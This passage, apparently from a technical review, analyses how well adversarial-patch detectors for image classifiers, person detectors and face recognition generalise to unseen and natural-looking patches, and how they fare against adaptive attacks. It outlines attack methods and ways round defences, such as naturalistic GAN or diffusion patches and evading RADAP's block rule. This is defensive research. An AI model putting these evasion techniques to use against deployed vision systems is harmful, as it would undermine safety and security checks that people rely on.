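accuracy = (c + r) / 2

In the ImageNet test with seen patches, the recommended detector, ViT with SGD, averages 96.5% accuracy across clean and patched images. Its accuracies on the two sets therefore add up to 193%, so its accuracy on clean images must be between 93% and 100%. That accuracy stays the same in the unseen-patch test because the clean images are the same. There the two accuracies add up to 153.8%, so the detector catches between 54% and 61% of unseen patches and misses at least 39%. The same calculation for VGG16 with SGD gives a catch rate of only about 40%.

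Averages also hide large differences among the nine test patches. VGG16, trained with SGD on patch 7 of the COCO set, had a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 18 points. Such a detector may recognise some new patches almost every time and do little better than chance on others.

### Why the best method on seen patches falls furthest

AdaBoost and random forest had the two highest scores on seen patches, but their scores fell the most on unseen ones. Both linear methods overtook them, and ViT features overtook VGG16 features. Kumar and Agarwal did not run experiments to explain these reversals, so the explanations below are conjecture.

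AdaBoost may miss new patches because it can detect the training patch after learning very little. Suppose five features are all 0 on clean images, and the training patch raises the first to 4 and the other four to 1. Checking whether the first feature is above 2 makes no errors, so AdaBoost stops there. A linear classifier might instead use weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The training patch would then score 16 + 4 = 20, and a threshold halfway between clean and patched images would be 10. If a new patch leaves the first feature at 0 and raises the other four to 3, its linear score is 12, so the linear classifier catches it but AdaBoost doesn't. If the new patch raised those four features only to 2, both classifiers would miss it.

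The results for individual training patches give this idea some support. With VGG16 features, patch 3 was the easiest to recognise for detectors trained on it, and AdaBoost scored 100% in both collections. Those detectors were also the worst at recognising other patches, where SGD scored 57% to 59%. A detector trained on a conspicuous pattern may rely on a cue that no other patch shares. But patch 3 was one of the better training patches for ViT with SGD, at 81% in both collections, so the pattern alone does not determine how well a detector transfers.

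The difference between VGG16 and ViT may come from how strongly the patches affect each network. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests of ordinary classifiers, the patches made VGG16 predict the attacker's chosen class on 11.74% of images, but ViT-B/16 on only 0.71%. VGG16 features might therefore carry traces of the target class, such as "banana" or "sock", and a detector that learned to recognize one class would be of little use against a patch aimed at another. Testing the detectors on new patches with the same target class would check this explanation.

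*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar failure in robust training, a different kind of defence. A model trained this way on patches with pixel-level noise stayed vulnerable to smoother patches with more natural shapes. According to the paper, the model had mainly learned the visual properties of its training patches.

### Noise and altered training images

Real cameras add noise, so Kumar and Agarwal repeated the tests with three kinds of noise that none of the detectors had been trained on. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, shot noise simulates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

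On seen patches, the accuracy of VGG16 with SGD fell only slightly, from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet. The drop was much larger than average for patch 4 on ImageNet, from 97% to 83%. On unseen patches, ViT with SGD lost about six points on each dataset, which left it at roughly 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. With the worst training patch on COCO, its accuracy was 60%.

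Noise also helps the attacker. Patches alone made ResNet-18 predict the attacker's chosen class on 46% of images, and adding noise raised this to 77% to 78%. Noise by itself would rarely produce that class, so the two seem to reinforce each other. Kumar and Agarwal also report large falls in accuracy with patches and noise together, such as from 60.85% to 12.49% for ResNet-50 with impulse noise. These falls are harder to interpret because the paper gives no results for noise without a patch.

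Altering the training images did little to improve a detector trained on only one patch. Kumar and Agarwal tested this with ViT, SGD and patch 4, one of the best training patches. Without alterations, accuracy was 85% on unseen patches and 80% on unseen patches with noise. RandAugment, which applies random edits, gave 86% and 78%. Cutout, which blanks out a random part of the picture, gave 83% and 81%, and strong changes of colour and geometry gave 86% and 81%. None of these methods adds a new adversarial pattern to the training data.

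Kumar and Agarwal conclude that adding noise during training does not help either, since accuracy "decreases from 85.26% to 79.81%". But those two numbers match the results without alterations, which are 85% without test noise and 80% with it. The drop may reflect noise in the test images, and if so, it is not evidence about noise in training. They credit their results to a "singularity-aware training objective" ("singularity" is their word for patches and noise), but they describe only classifiers with default settings and no such objective.

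### Retraining the whole network

The case for simple classifiers would be stronger if they clearly beat neural networks trained for the same job. *Benchmarking Image Classifiers for Physical Out-of-Distribution Examples Detection* (Ojaswee, Agarwal and Ratha, 2023) had already found unseen patches hard to detect. A companion paper by Ojaswee and Agarwal, *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, reports results for individual networks. They added a few layers to four image networks and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on clean images and one of the same ten patches.

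The best network, Xception, averaged 78.2% on ImageNet across all ten patches, including the one used for training. If it was nearly perfect on the training patch, its average on the other nine was about 76%, close to the 76.9% for ViT with SGD. When Ojaswee and Agarwal tested the ImageNet-trained detectors on COCO photographs, Xception fell to 71.6%, so part of what it had learned also depended on the photographs.

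Another of the four, NASMobileNet, lost only three points between seen and unseen patches, but its accuracy on seen patches was at least 17 points below that of the other three. The small drop is little evidence that it generalises well, because it barely recognised the patch it was trained on.

Kumar and Agarwal fine-tuned two of these networks again for their own comparison. ViT with SGD performed better except on ImageNet, where MobileNetV2 had the higher average but its results varied more from patch to patch.

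That comparison omits AdvPatchXAI, which had done much better. AdvPatchXAI trains a whole network to recognise a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, and classifies a picture by which prototypes it contains. Trained on one COCO patch and tested on the other nine, it averaged 91% with a ResNet-50 network and between 87% and 90% with three other networks. The ResNet-50 version scored nearly as well on ImageNet photographs. A detector trained on one patch can therefore do better than the 77% to 80% reported in the later paper.

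The choice of training patch still made a big difference. Across the four networks, accuracy on unseen patches ranged from 65% to 99% on COCO. Training on patch 4 gave at least 96% for all four, while the ViT version reached only 67% after training on patch 5. A defender who has collected one patch cannot know in advance how well a detector trained on it will work on others.

Kumar and Agarwal also report at least 88% accuracy for AdvPatchXAI under white-box attacks, including one that used BPDA. They say the attacks followed benchmark settings, but don't say how large the changes could be or whether they stayed inside the patch. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second network were the easiest to evade, so this result needs a more detailed test before anyone relies on it.

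### How far the results reach

This test covers the mildest of the four senses of "unseen" set out earlier, a new pattern from a known method. The same optimisation produced all ten patches, against the same three networks and at the same size. None is designed to imitate an ordinary picture or evade a detector. A detector that misses 40% of these patches is unlikely to do better on patches from a different method.

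The training, however, was far more restricted than in any practical defence. The detector saw one fixed pattern 1,200 times and could do well on that data without learning what patches have in common. PatchZero's detectors trained on patches made separately for each photograph, and most of these detectors transferred well to closely related attacks. Kumar and Agarwal did not try training on nine patches and testing on the tenth, which would show how quickly the gap in accuracy between known and new patches closes as the training set grows more varied. Their results are good evidence that high accuracy on a known patch is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, but weak evidence about detectors trained on thousands of patterns.

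Pintor and colleagues worry that defences in general are becoming too specific to current benchmarks. They recommend testing each defence on a wider set of benchmarks and offer *ImageNet-Patch* as a quick first check. A detector that passed Kumar and Agarwal's test would have passed only that first check.

Locating a new patch may be easier than the yes-or-no results suggest. In a small additional experiment, Kumar and Agarwal trained the object detector Faster R-CNN to draw a box around patch 0 or patch 1 on COCO images, then tested it on five patches. The average overlap between the predicted and true boxes (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was about 98% for the training patch and between 93% and 96% for the others. For a patch 50 pixels wide, a box of the right size placed just over one pixel to the side would have a 95% overlap.

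Those boxes would cover nearly all of a patch, but the experiment used no clean images in training or testing. Faster R-CNN could therefore succeed by marking the most patch-like square in every picture. PatchZero includes clean images in its training to prevent this.

None of these experiments includes harmless patches, such as squares of random noise, so they cannot show whether a detector responds to anything specific to attacks. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in tests on models that operate a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its detector is a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state. When the classifier detects a patch, the system weakens one internal feature associated with patches and does not change the image.

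The detector flagged its training patch in every frame, but flagged only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one. It also flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, which was not optimised to do harm. A second detector, trained on a pasted picture of a robot gripper, flagged only 20% of the noise patches. The patches each detector flagged therefore depended on how its training patch looked. Horiba and colleagues did not test either detector on an adversarial patch it had not been trained on, and leave unseen attacks to future work.

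## Natural-looking patches and adaptive attacks in a 2025 benchmark

If a patch detector mainly learns what its training patches look like, an attacker should be able to evade it with a patch that looks different. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences against attacks that produce either pictures of dogs or coloured noise. All their scores are for object detection, specifically finding people in photographs.

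### How the benchmark works

Zheng and colleagues ran 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors, from the older YOLOv2 to the transformer-based Deformable DETR. Eight of the methods produced one patch for each detector, or 88 in total, and their supplement lists six more patches from the other five methods. Each of the 94 patches appears in 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000. The photographs come from COCO and from INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs.

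Every patch is universal, like the toaster sticker, and targets one object detector f. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the patch

δ* = arg min_δ E[ ℓ(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) ] + λ · TV(δ)

Here ℓ is typically the model's confidence that a person is present, which the attacker wants to lower. As before, A transforms the patch and pastes it into photograph x. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so including it favours smoother patches. Liu and colleagues trained Segment and Complete on PGD patches made without this term.

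The benchmark puts a copy of the patch on every labelled person to hide them from the object detector, so a picture of a crowd contains many patches. The main score is average precision (AP) for the class "person". The eleven object detectors average 92.70 without patches. The attacks target only the object detectors, not the defenses, except in a separate adaptive test.

### Pictures from a generative model

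AdvPatch, one of the noise-like attacks in the benchmark, adjusts the patch's pixels directly. A naturalistic attack changes the input of a generative model instead. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* introduced the version that the benchmark calls GNAP. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has learned from photographs to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z). The attacker leaves the GAN unchanged and searches for a good z:

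z* = arg min_z E[ ℓ(f(A(x, G(z), t)), y) ]

At each step, the attacker generates a picture with the GAN, pastes it onto images of people and measures how confidently the object detector detects the people. The gradient then passes back through the object detector and the GAN to the GAN's input, z. Because the GAN turns most inputs into a plausible picture, the patch can change a lot and still look like a dog.

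The attack in *Diffusion to Confusion*, which the benchmark calls DM-NAP, uses a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian". The attacker stops partway, when the picture is still 40% to 60% of the way to pure noise, and adjusts it so that the completed picture hides people. Much less noise leaves too little freedom to change the picture, and much more makes the gradients vanish. Without the prompt, the patch did comparable damage only when it no longer looked natural, so requiring a natural look limits the attacker to a smaller set of patches.

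### How Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard learn to find patches

Besides Segment and Complete, two defences in the benchmark use patch detectors trained on attack examples. Ad-YOLO, from *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), adds "patch" to the classes that YOLOv2 recognises, so one network finds both people and patches. Its training data combines ordinary photographs from Pascal VOC and INRIA with patched INRIA images. The patched images came from adversarial training, which alternated between improving the patches to fool the model and training the model to resist them.

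Against white-box patches, Ad-YOLO scored 80.31 AP on people, compared with 33.93 for plain YOLOv2, and it lost only 0.70 points of mAP on clean Pascal VOC images. In that test, Ad-YOLO detected the people itself, without removing the patches. Zheng and colleagues instead turn its "patch" boxes into a mask, fill the masked area and pass the image to one of the eleven object detectors.

Using one network to detect both people and patches has a drawback. One patch in the benchmark makes YOLOv2 report a person who isn't there, so a higher AP here means the attack works better. Ad-YOLO lowered the AP only from 35.43 to 35.13, while Segment and Complete lowered it to 18.23 and NAPGuard to 1.04. Zheng and colleagues explain that Ad-YOLO can still recognise people, so it mistakes the patch for a person and leaves it in place.

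In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid that conflict by replacing all of an object-detection model's classes with the single class "patch". They designed the detector for naturalistic patches, on the theory that a patch's harmful content is mostly in its high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. They argue that this detail resembles the surroundings in a naturalistic patch, so a detector has trouble learning what to look for.

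NAPGuard's training therefore uses a sharpened copy of each image, x_s = x − ∇²x. The Laplacian ∇² measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours, and subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere. The patch then stands out less from its surroundings. The network minimises

(1 − α) · L_d(x) + α · L_d(x_s) + β · ‖F(x) − F(x_s)‖²

L_d is the usual loss for detecting the patch, F(x) is the network's internal features, and α and β weight the terms. The first two terms train the network to find the patch in both versions of the image, and the last trains it to compute similar features for them.

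At test time, NAPGuard also blurs parts of the image before detecting patches. It removes the high frequencies from a copy, marks where the remaining values are unusually large, and blurs those areas in the original. Wu and colleagues intend this to suppress natural detail while preserving the attack's pattern.

NAPGuard's training examples come from GAP, a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. GAP includes nine GNAP and three DM-NAP patches, so the benchmark's two naturalistic attacks may not have been new to NAPGuard. Segment and Complete, in contrast, was trained only on PGD patches.

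### The patches that escape

Zheng and colleagues compared three noise-like attacks with the two naturalistic ones. T-SEA varies the images, the model and the patch during optimisation so that the patch also works against other object detectors. TC-EGA makes a repeating texture that should work from many angles. AdvPatch is the older attack on person detection described above. The table gives person AP without a defence, the change in AP with each defence, and an overlap score in percent.

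| Attack | AP, no defence | Segment and Complete: change | overlap | Ad-YOLO: change | overlap | NAPGuard: change | overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | 21.22 | +19.73 | 22.39 | +42.64 | 77.18 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | 31.84 | +19.91 | 35.90 | +23.79 | 49.23 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | 20.92 | +23.45 | 17.85 | +40.47 | 65.18 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.48 | −0.01 | 0.07 | +2.00 | 4.61 | +7.78 | 10.59 |
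| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.23 | +0.19 | 1.32 | +0.93 | 1.84 | +2.78 | 35.01 |

Segment and Complete adds 18.48 points under AdvPatch but essentially nothing under the naturalistic attacks. Ad-YOLO does little better against those attacks. NAPGuard recovers the most of the three, but it adds only 2.78 points under DM-NAP.

These gains are small partly because the attacks are weak. The object detectors' AP stays above 70 under both naturalistic attacks, a drop of only about 20 points from 92.70, whereas AdvPatch lowers it by 59. Even a perfect mask couldn't restore all of that, because the patch hides part of the person. To gain 18 points under GNAP, a defence would have to undo nearly the whole attack.

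The defences recovered a smaller share of the lost points under the naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, than under AdvPatch. Segment and Complete recovered 31% of the points lost to AdvPatch and at most 1% of those lost to either naturalistic attack. Ad-YOLO's share fell from 40% under AdvPatch to 10% under GNAP and 4% under DM-NAP. Some of the DM-NAP loss could be recovered, since PAD, a defence that does not train on attack examples, added 13.36 points on those images.

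The overlap score measures the detector's misses more directly because it does not depend on how much damage the patch does. It divides the area that the masks and patches share by the total area they cover, pooled over all images.

Segment and Complete's masks overlapped the GNAP patches by only 0.07%. If the masks contained no pixels outside the patches, they covered fewer than two pixels of a 50 by 50 patch on average. Large masks in the wrong places could also produce a low score, but they would have hidden people and lowered AP. AP did not change, so the masks were probably almost empty.

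*Diffusion to Confusion* tested Segment and Complete against strong attacks, using the same pretrained segmenter in front of YOLOv2. AdvPatch lowered mAP to 2.68, and the defence raised it to 24.53. With a GAN-made patch, the defence raised mAP from 12.06 to 16.32, and with a diffusion-made patch, mAP was 11.62 both with and without the defence. An unoptimised patch left mAP at 62.74, so the diffusion-made patch did a lot of damage that the defence could in principle have undone.

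Naturalistic patches can be stronger than those in the benchmark. When the diffusion attack targeted nine object detectors in turn, their scores fell to between 9 and 39. Differences in patch size and scoring may explain part of the gap between these results and the benchmark's 71.23.

Segment and Complete looks better in the benchmark's summary table than in the per-attack results. Average AP is 60.88 with the defence and 30.74 without it, an apparent gain of 30 points, but the undefended figure seems to be calculated on a different basis. The undefended scores for the five attacks in the table above add up to 259.58. If they cover all eleven object detectors, the average over the eight attacks run on every object detector would be at least 32.4, which is higher than the reported 30.74, even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero. Over those five attacks, the average gain is only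 9 points.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar patches

Wu and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches are hard to defend against because of their high frequencies. Zheng and colleagues disagree and argue that these patches are unlike the examples that defences learn from. A defender would need to process fine detail better under the first explanation and train on more varied patches under the second.

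Zheng and colleagues first measured how much of each patch lies at high and low frequencies. Their histograms show little difference between naturalistic and noise-like patches at high frequencies, which is evidence against the idea that naturalistic patches escape detection because they have less fine detail. This doesn't fully answer Wu and colleagues, whose claim is about how closely a patch's detail matches its surroundings. A histogram also shows only how much detail there is, not how it is arranged, so a dog's fur and coloured noise could have similar histograms.

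For their own explanation, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how much two collections of images differ. An image network turns every picture into a list of features, and each collection is summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical collections score 0, and less similar ones score higher. Zheng and colleagues give the scores for patches optimised against three object detectors. The table shows the lowest and highest score in each group.

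| Patches optimised against | Noise-like to noise-like | Noise-like to naturalistic | Noise-like to clean | Naturalistic to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 57–75 | 149–173 | 91–127 | 156–159 |
| Deformable DETR | 61–97 | 107–137 | 94–111 | 108–112 |
| YOLOv2 | 63–163 | 90–247 | 68–199 | 100–198 |

With Faster R-CNN, the noise-like patches form a close group and the naturalistic ones are far from it, as Zheng and colleagues describe. The gap is smaller with Deformable DETR, and with YOLOv2 the two groups' ranges overlap.

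The exception on YOLOv2 is the TC-EGA patch, which gets past both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. It is not naturalistic, but it is far from the other two noise-like patches, at distances of 142 and 163. With NAPGuard in front of YOLOv2, AP was 72.87 under T-SEA and 68.44 under AdvPatch, but only 47.48 under TC-EGA. This supports the explanation based on training data, because an unfamiliar patch got past both detectors without looking natural. However, it is a single case, and the AP scores also depend on how strong each attack is.

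The naturalistic patches are no closer to clean images than the noise-like ones are, and with Faster R-CNN they are further away. By this measure, at least, they do not evade detection by resembling ordinary photographs. They also differ considerably from each other, with a distance of 138 between GNAP and DM-NAP on Faster R-CNN, so training a detector to find one may help little with the other.

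None of these scores measures how far a new patch is from the examples used to train a particular detector, which is the distance most relevant to the argument. For instance, the comparison does not include the PGD patches used to train Segment and Complete. FID also reflects texture along with the other features the image network detects, so it cannot rule out texture as the reason these patches are unfamiliar.

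Training experiments are better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the three detectors on their own varied patches, all three improved. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, fine-tuning Segment and Complete on diffusion-made patches raised its score under that attack from 11.62 to 29.19. These results show that the training data was at least part of the problem. Fine detail may still play a role, because training on new patches also exposes a detector to new kinds of detail. The two explanations are compatible, since a naturalistic patch may be unfamiliar because it lacks noisy texture.

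### An adaptive attack with a different result

The two groups also disagree about how well Segment and Complete resists an informed attacker. Liu and colleagues found that making the attack adaptive lowered mAP by only about one point with 100 by 100 patches, but Zheng and colleagues describe the defence as easily bypassed.

The way the attackers computed gradients probably doesn't explain this. Zheng and colleagues reproduced the adaptive attacks that the developers of five defences, including Segment and Complete, had already tried. For Segment and Complete, that means using the straight-through estimator at the thresholds. Zheng and colleagues also used the published weights and settings, so poor retraining is not the cause. However, Liu and colleagues trained separate segmenters for everyday photographs, overhead images and printed patches, and Zheng and colleagues don't specify in the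 supplement which one they used.

The patches differ much more. Liu and colleagues fitted a new square patch to each photograph, placed it at a random position, and scored all object classes. The benchmark uses universal patches, often smoother, that cover part of every person, and it scores only the person class. The supplement does not say whether the reproduced attack used Liu and colleagues' placement or the benchmark's. The benchmark's is more likely, because its other hiding attacks all put patches on people.

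The benchmark's patches may be harder for this particular segmenter to find, although being universal does not make them stronger. The segmenter's self adversarial training used patches produced by 200 steps of PGD, and a smoothed pattern optimised over a whole dataset can look quite different. Placement also matters, because a missed patch on a person directly affects an object that counts in the evaluation, while one at a random place may cover only background.

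The downstream-only results support this explanation, because the gap appears even when the attacker ignores the defence. In Liu and colleagues' tests on COCO, Segment and Complete recovered 88% of the points lost to 100 by 100 patches. In the benchmark, it recovered 22% to 31% of those lost to the three noise-like attacks, and its masks overlapped poorly with the patches. An adaptive attacker therefore has little to change, since the segmenter already mostly misses these patches.

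The number of patches does not seem to be another cause, even though shape completion can fail when an image contains several. Zheng and colleagues also tested T-SEA with one, two and three patches, and the benefit of Segment and Complete hardly changed. It was 29.7, 28.7 and 30.2 points on YOLOv3, and 23.7, 24.6 and 24.9 points on Faster R-CNN.

No one has yet tested Liu and colleagues' patches placed on people, or the benchmark's patches placed at random positions, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. The small drop that Liu and colleagues measured did not carry over to the benchmark.

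Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard also failed against adaptive attacks. Their developers had not provided such attacks, so Zheng and colleagues built them by adding each detector's output to the attacker's loss, much as Metzen and colleagues had done in 2017. Of the defences that look for patches with a detection or segmentation network, only PAD was largely unaffected.

PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network, and the attack could not get gradients through the defence. Zheng and colleagues instead constrained the patch to match its surroundings. They attribute PAD's robustness partly to this difficulty with gradients, and the robustness of another defence, DIFFender, partly to its randomness. Athalye and colleagues got around both missing and random gradients in 2018, so a better attack may still defeat both defences.

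### Finding the patch and recovering the answer

Researchers often judge a patch detector by how accurately it locates patches. Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard improves AP for finding naturalistic patches by 60.24 points on average. But Zheng and colleagues found that this accuracy does not predict how well the downstream model recovers. NAPGuard located patches best of all the defences they compared, but NutNet protected the object detectors best despite being only average at locating patches.

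Overlap was only loosely connected to the gain in AP. Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and PAD had almost the same overlap on T-SEA, between 21% and 24%, but they raised AP by 12, 20 and 37 points respectively. On DM-NAP, PAD raised AP by 13.36 points with an overlap of 19%, while NAPGuard raised it by only 2.78 points with an overlap of 35%.

One reason is that the overlap score treats a missed patch pixel and a wrongly marked background pixel alike, though they affect the downstream model very differently. If a patch has 100 pixels, a mask that covers 60 of them and nothing else scores 60%, but it leaves 40 pixels under the attacker's control, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. A mask that covers all 100 plus 300 background pixels removes the whole patch but scores only 25%.

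The score can also mislead because it pools pixels across images, so large patches count for more than small ones. If a detector perfectly masks a 10,000-pixel patch in one photograph and misses a 400-pixel patch in another, the pooled score is 96%, though the attack succeeded in half the images. Averaging the two photographs' scores gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues report both versions. The pooled score was higher for all three detectors trained on attack examples, which suggests that they find large patches more easily than small ones.

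Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object instead, because it agrees well with how often attacks succeed. This is expected, since both measures are computed from the downstream model's output. A very low overlap score is still useful, because a detector whose masks hardly touch the patch cannot remove it. A score of 0.07% is therefore good evidence that the detector missed the patch, although a score of 20% is little help in judging recovery.

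Large masks can also make detection worse. On clean images, Zheng and colleagues found that the three detectors trained on attack examples lowered the average AP of 92.70 by at most 0.02 points, while PAD lowered it by 1.3 and NutNet by 3.3. The problem was more serious for PAD when they photographed 30 printed patches at various distances, angles and light levels. PAD found and removed the patches but often marked the people as well, and several defences that had done worse than PAD on digital images did better in this physical test.

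## Training on a wider range of patches

If detectors miss natural-looking patches because their training data contained nothing similar, a defender can train them on more kinds of patch. Zheng and colleagues retrained the three defences in their benchmark that learn from attack examples (Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard) on the benchmark's own patches, but kept two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training set. The table gives AP for finding people in the cleaned images, before and after retraining.

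| Attack | NAPGuard | Ad-YOLO | Segment and Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak (held out) | 52.21 → 73.16 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 4.17 → 71.29 |
| AdvTshirt (held out) | 50.21 → 70.89 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| T-SEA | 83.61 → 86.31 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 51.82 → 71.61 |
| TC-EGA | 68.51 → 85.30 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 58.16 → 71.36 |
| AdvPatch | 78.45 → 85.10 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 56.53 → 73.29 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 78.96 → 85.42 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 70.03 → 76.86 |
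| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.37 → 85.71 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 68.50 → 76.48 |

All 21 scores rose, by an average of 15.09 points, the figure Zheng and colleagues quote as the benefit of their dataset. The average gain was 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training set and 28.7 on the two held out. The detectors gained more on those two because they started much lower on them. Segment and Complete's rise from 4.17 to 71.29 accounts for a fifth of the total gain.

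### What the held-out attacks test

Results on the five attacks in the training set give little evidence about how the detectors handle new patches. Zheng and colleagues assign 56,400 of the benchmark's images to training. Each patch has 1,000 images, so the split cannot have kept every patch entirely in one set. It probably puts 600 images of every patch into training and 400 into the test. The detectors would then have been trained on the same patterns they are tested on, but in different photographs, as in Kumar and Agarwal's "seen" test.

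Performance on those five attacks also did not reliably predict performance on the two held-out attacks. After retraining, Ad-YOLO averages about 74 on the five, as does Segment and Complete, but on the held-out two Ad-YOLO averages only 30 and Segment and Complete averages 68. NAPGuard averages 86 on the five and 72 on the held-out two.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a detector overfits when its training set covers few kinds of patch, but they do not explain why Ad-YOLO gained so little under AdvCloak. It may be because Ad-YOLO tends to mistake patches for people, which more patch examples might not fix. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ad-YOLO gained 29 points under AdvTshirt, more than NAPGuard did. Segment and Complete had the most to gain from new data because its published version was trained only on PGD patches.

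The held-out patches are new in pattern and method but perhaps not in style. Zheng and colleagues group AdvCloak and AdvTshirt with T-SEA and AdvPatch, as attacks that start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt also aim to hide people, as the training attacks do. A harder test would train only on noise-like patches and hold out GNAP and DM-NAP, the two naturalistic attacks that caused the original problem. The experiment shows that a varied training set can help against a new method of a familiar kind, but it doesn't test an unfamiliar kind or an attacker who targets the retrained detector.

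### Random shapes for face recognition

A defender can also generate varied training patches instead of collecting them. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this for face recognition, where an attacker may wear a patch as glasses, a sticker or a respirator mask. It trains a patch segmenter on patches with random outlines. (Liu, Shen and colleagues are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built Segment and Complete.)

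To make an outline, the program draws a random complex number Zᵢⱼ for every spatial frequency in a 112 by 112 image. It divides each number by a power of its frequency, which weakens rapid changes and keeps broad ones, and converts the result back into an image:

G = normalise( Re( IDFT( Zᵢⱼ / freqᵢⱼ^δ ) ) )

IDFT is the inverse discrete Fourier transform, Re takes the real part, and a larger δ makes G smoother. The program picks λ at random between 0.02 and 0.3 and keeps that fraction of the pixels, choosing those with the highest values in G. Because G varies gradually across the image, the kept pixels cluster into regions. At λ = 0.1, these regions cover 1,254 of the 12,544 pixels.

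Only the patch's outline is synthetic. The pixels inside it come from ordinary masked PGD against a face recognition network, run for a random number of steps between 1 and 1,000. RADAP therefore trains the segmenter on many shapes and attack strengths, but only on textures produced by one method.

The training loss puts extra weight on the patch's border. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by exp(β · |∇M|), where M is the true mask and |∇M| measures how sharply the mask changes at that pixel. Away from the border, the gradient is zero and the weight is 1. Along a straight vertical or horizontal edge, the filter that Liu, Shen and colleagues use gives a gradient of 4, so with β = 1 a border pixel counts about 55 times as much as a pixel away from the border. PatchZero handled missed border pixels by enlarging the mask afterwards, whereas this loss is meant to prevent the misses.

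Liu, Shen and colleagues also retrained the face recognition network on pictures with random island shapes blanked out. This helps the network recognise partly covered faces, but it means the downstream model has to be modified. With glasses-shaped patches and a perfect mask, the original network identified 64.23% of faces and the retrained one 91.42%. Retraining also explains why RADAP is more accurate on clean images than the original network with no defence (94% against 89%).

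The table shows identification accuracy in percent for 100 known people. Every result uses the retrained network. The attacker wants the system to misidentify the wearer. RADAP uses the "block rule" as a fallback when the segmenter is attacked.

| | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Random islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 17.22 | 6.40 |
| Perfect mask | 91.42 | 92.56 | 87.46 | 92.12 | 78.90 |
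| Segment and Complete | 29.50 | 92.49 | 83.47 | 90.17 | 24.09 |
| RADAP, no block rule | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |
| RADAP, no block rule, adaptive attack | 16.45 | 71.90 | 4.61 | 61.38 | 26.40 |
| RADAP with block rule | 84.72 | 91.28 | 83.55 | 89.97 | 69.79 |
| RADAP with block rule, adaptive attack | 82.85 | 91.15 | 81.81 | 89.76 | 69.75 |

When the attacker does not try to fool the segmenter, RADAP without the block rule scores within 0.1 points of a perfect mask for every shape, including glasses, stickers and respirators, which were not in its training data. Segment and Complete does almost as well on stickers but fails on glasses, whose thin frames do not resemble the squares it searches for.

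On island-shaped patches, training on random islands helped slightly more than edge weighting, but either one alone gave most of the benefit. A segmenter trained on rectangles with the ordinary loss reached 65.87%. Training on islands instead raised this to 78.76%. Adding edge weights while still training only on rectangles did nearly as well, at 77.57%, and using both gave 78.86%.

RADAP's accuracy also stayed within 1.5 points of the PGD results under three attack methods absent from training, and within 0.2 points when the attacker tried to impersonate a particular person. Liu, Shen and colleagues then put the same segmenter in front of five networks that check whether two photographs show the same person, including people outside the training data. They set each network to accept one impostor in a thousand. With glasses-shaped patches and no block rule, the networks accepted 80% to 99%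 of genuine matches, compared with at most 6.5% with Segment and Complete.

None of these tests changes the visual style much. The attacks all optimise for a face recognition network, and the default settings limit each pixel's change to 0.3. RADAP shows that a defender can cover unfamiliar shapes by sampling shapes at random, because a few random numbers are enough to describe a shape. No one has a similar method for sampling every texture or picture an attacker might use.

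### A fallback when the segmenter is under attack

Training on patches of varied shapes did not protect the segmenter from an attacker who knew about it. Without the block rule, an adaptive attack with respirator-shaped patches cut accuracy from 87.46% to 4.61%.

The block rule divides the mask into 64 blocks of 14 by 14 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 of a block's 196 pixels, RADAP covers the whole block; otherwise, it clears the block's marks. RADAP still covers a block if an attacker hides 90% of the patch in it from the segmenter. Unlike shape completion in Segment and Complete, the rule needs no assumption about the outline or number of patches. When no one attacks the segmenter, performance drops by 7 points on glasses and 9 on random islands because the blocks also cover part of the face around a patch.

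With the rule in place, the adaptive attack lowers accuracy by at most two points. As with Segment and Complete, the drop may be this small because the attack is weak. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe using a sigmoid to supply a substitute gradient for the threshold on the segmenter's output, but they describe no substitute for the block rule, which also has a threshold. An attacker who knew the rule would try to keep each block at 14 marks or fewer, and could add a penalty for every mark above 14, but they report no such attack.

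### Producing patches more cheaply

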